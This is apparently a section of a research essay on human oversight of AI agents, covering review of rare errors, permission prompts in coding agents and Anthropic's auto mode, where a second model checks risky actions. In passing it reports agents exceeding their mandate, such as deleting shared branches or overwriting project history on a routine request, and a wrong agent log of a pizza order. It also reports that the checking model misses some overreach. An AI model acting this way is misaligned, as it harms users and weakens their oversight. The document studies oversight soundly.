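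A driver corrects the steering as the car moves, but someone who delegates to an agent sees the situation only when she gives the instruction and when the agent has finished. She can't correct anything in between, and she has to work out what changed from memory or from a report. A participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study described drifting away while an AI tool worked and then thinking, "oh, wait a second, what actually happened?" The report may also be wrong, as the log of the pizza order was.

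An accident at one of the 1997 debates shows the same problem on a small scale. Alan Wexelblat took photographs with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, which focused on whatever was in a narrow area at the centre of the frame. He pointed it at the stage in general, and it focused on a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman discovered this only when he went through the slides, almost all of which were unusable. He blamed himself for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat for how he used it, and perhaps the manufacturer for not providing enough feedback.

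Small edits make it easier to connect an action with its effect. In the mapping study, one near-novice changed the data column and the colour bands by hand and watched the numbers in the program change each time. An agent could make the same edits, along with 50 others, before anyone looked. Magentic-UI offers a live view of its browser, but a person who delegates a task to save time will save little if they watch all of it.

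### Rare errors among many outputs

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 answers, 2% of them are wrong, and a reviewer catches half the errors, or 10 of 20. Catching half is realistic for attentive people with about five minutes per answer, since participants in the checklist study caught 13 of 24. At four minutes each, reviewing all 1,000 answers would take her nearly 67 hours, or 6 hours and 40 minutes for each error caught.

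She will probably also reject some right answers. The table assumes she does this 5% of the time and compares the example with a test in which half the answers are wrong.

| | 2% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 20 | 500 |
| Errors caught | 10 | 250 |
| Right answers rejected | 49 | 25 |
| Share of rejected answers that are wrong | 17% | 91% |
| Correct judgements overall | 94.1% | 72.5% |
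| Correct judgements if she accepts everything | 98% | 50% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns. In the test, nine in ten of her rejections are justified, while in the example five in six are false alarms. Her overall accuracy in the example would be higher if she accepted everything without reading it, but all 20 errors would get through. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of oversight when errors are rare, and studies should report missed errors and false alarms separately.

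The calculation also assumes that the reviewer stays just as alert when errors are rare. In the checklist study, half the answers were wrong, so participants regularly had something to find. If only one answer in 50 is wrong, she may have stopped looking closely by the time she reaches it.

### Permission requests in coding agents

Coding agents that ask for permission before they act provide evidence from real use. Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. The post also explains auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) had announced this alternative in March. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the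 approval rate at 97%. The two figures may not be directly comparable, so they don't establish that people became less careful.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of requests if only 2% were harmful. To test whether people read the requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment and replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A reviewer who caught errors at the testers' overall rate would find about three of the 20 in the earlier example, though approving a command is a different task from checking an answer.

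Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers refused only six that it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. Anthropic published these results in support of its own feature. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual, but they knew somebody was evaluating them, and the command was supposed to be obvious.

Anthropic's evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and the users hadn't been randomly assigned to the two modes.

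Part of the difficulty is probably that a permission request may show a command without showing what it would affect. One agent, told to "clean up old branches" of a program, listed the branches on the shared server, picked some by a pattern in their names and tried to delete them. A developer who sees only the delete command has the same problem as the person who typed `rm draft*`. She can read the pattern, but she needs a list of the branches it matches. The user may also have meant only the branches on their own computer, and someone else couldn't tell that from the command, however carefully they read it.

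People are more critical of plans. Claude Code users rejected 39% of them. Plans may be easier to judge because they describe the work in ordinary language, and more worth checking because a long series of commands usually follows. However, people may reject a plan because they have thought of something better, and the rejection rate doesn't measure how many flawed plans they approved.

By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that let certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered every program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. Such a rule is a saved control like the ones in OOPrompt, and it has the same weakness in new situations. A user who creates a Python rule to avoid approving a harmless test also lets the agent run any Python code it writes later.

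Auto mode treats actions differently depending on whether people can undo them. The agent can edit files within the project without a check, because the developer can reverse the edits using the saved history. The checking model concentrates on actions that could do lasting damage, and it doesn't read the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but false justification can't influence it. In Anthropic's March results, the checking model blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far.

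In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change) doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the project's history. In October 2026, OpenAI reported similar cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as broader permission than anyone intended.

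Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. For most other work, instead of approving commands, users decide which services to trust and which kinds of action to block. These decisions are closer to writing criteria in EvalGen, which people can also get wrong.

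### How exploration can improve oversight

Exploration can also make people better reviewers by teaching them what the model usually does and what they want. They need some idea of both to notice that something is wrong. Several people who tried the instruments built by Riche and colleagues described learning this way. One said that seeing several pictures at once "helps to get a better idea of what you like", and another used prompt fragments to see how the model had divided up a request. Shankar and colleagues' participants likewise worked out their criteria by looking at outputs.

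Eight of the twelve people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study gave the agent requests without knowing whether it could complete them. They expected to learn over time what it was good at and where to focus their checking, which is sensible when nobody can check everything. Shneiderman's chart of young offenders is an even stronger example of checking through exploration, because people who had no list of errors to look for explored the data and found cases that broke the 25-day rule.

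Exploration works best for errors that follow a pattern. People who changed the socioeconomic setting on Chen and colleagues' dashboard could see direct flights to Hawaii disappear, and could repeat the comparison at will. Occasional errors are much harder to learn about this way. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, someone who tries it 20 times has only about a 33% chance of seeing a mistake, and may end up trusting it too much. She may also get used to the model's faults and lower her standards, which might explain some of the criteria drift in the EvalGen study.

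These studies didn't directly test how much exploration helps, so this is still unknown. A direct test could let one group experiment with a model for an hour while another group spends the hour reading about it. Both groups would then check the same new outputs, only a few of which contain errors, and the researchers would count the errors each group missed.
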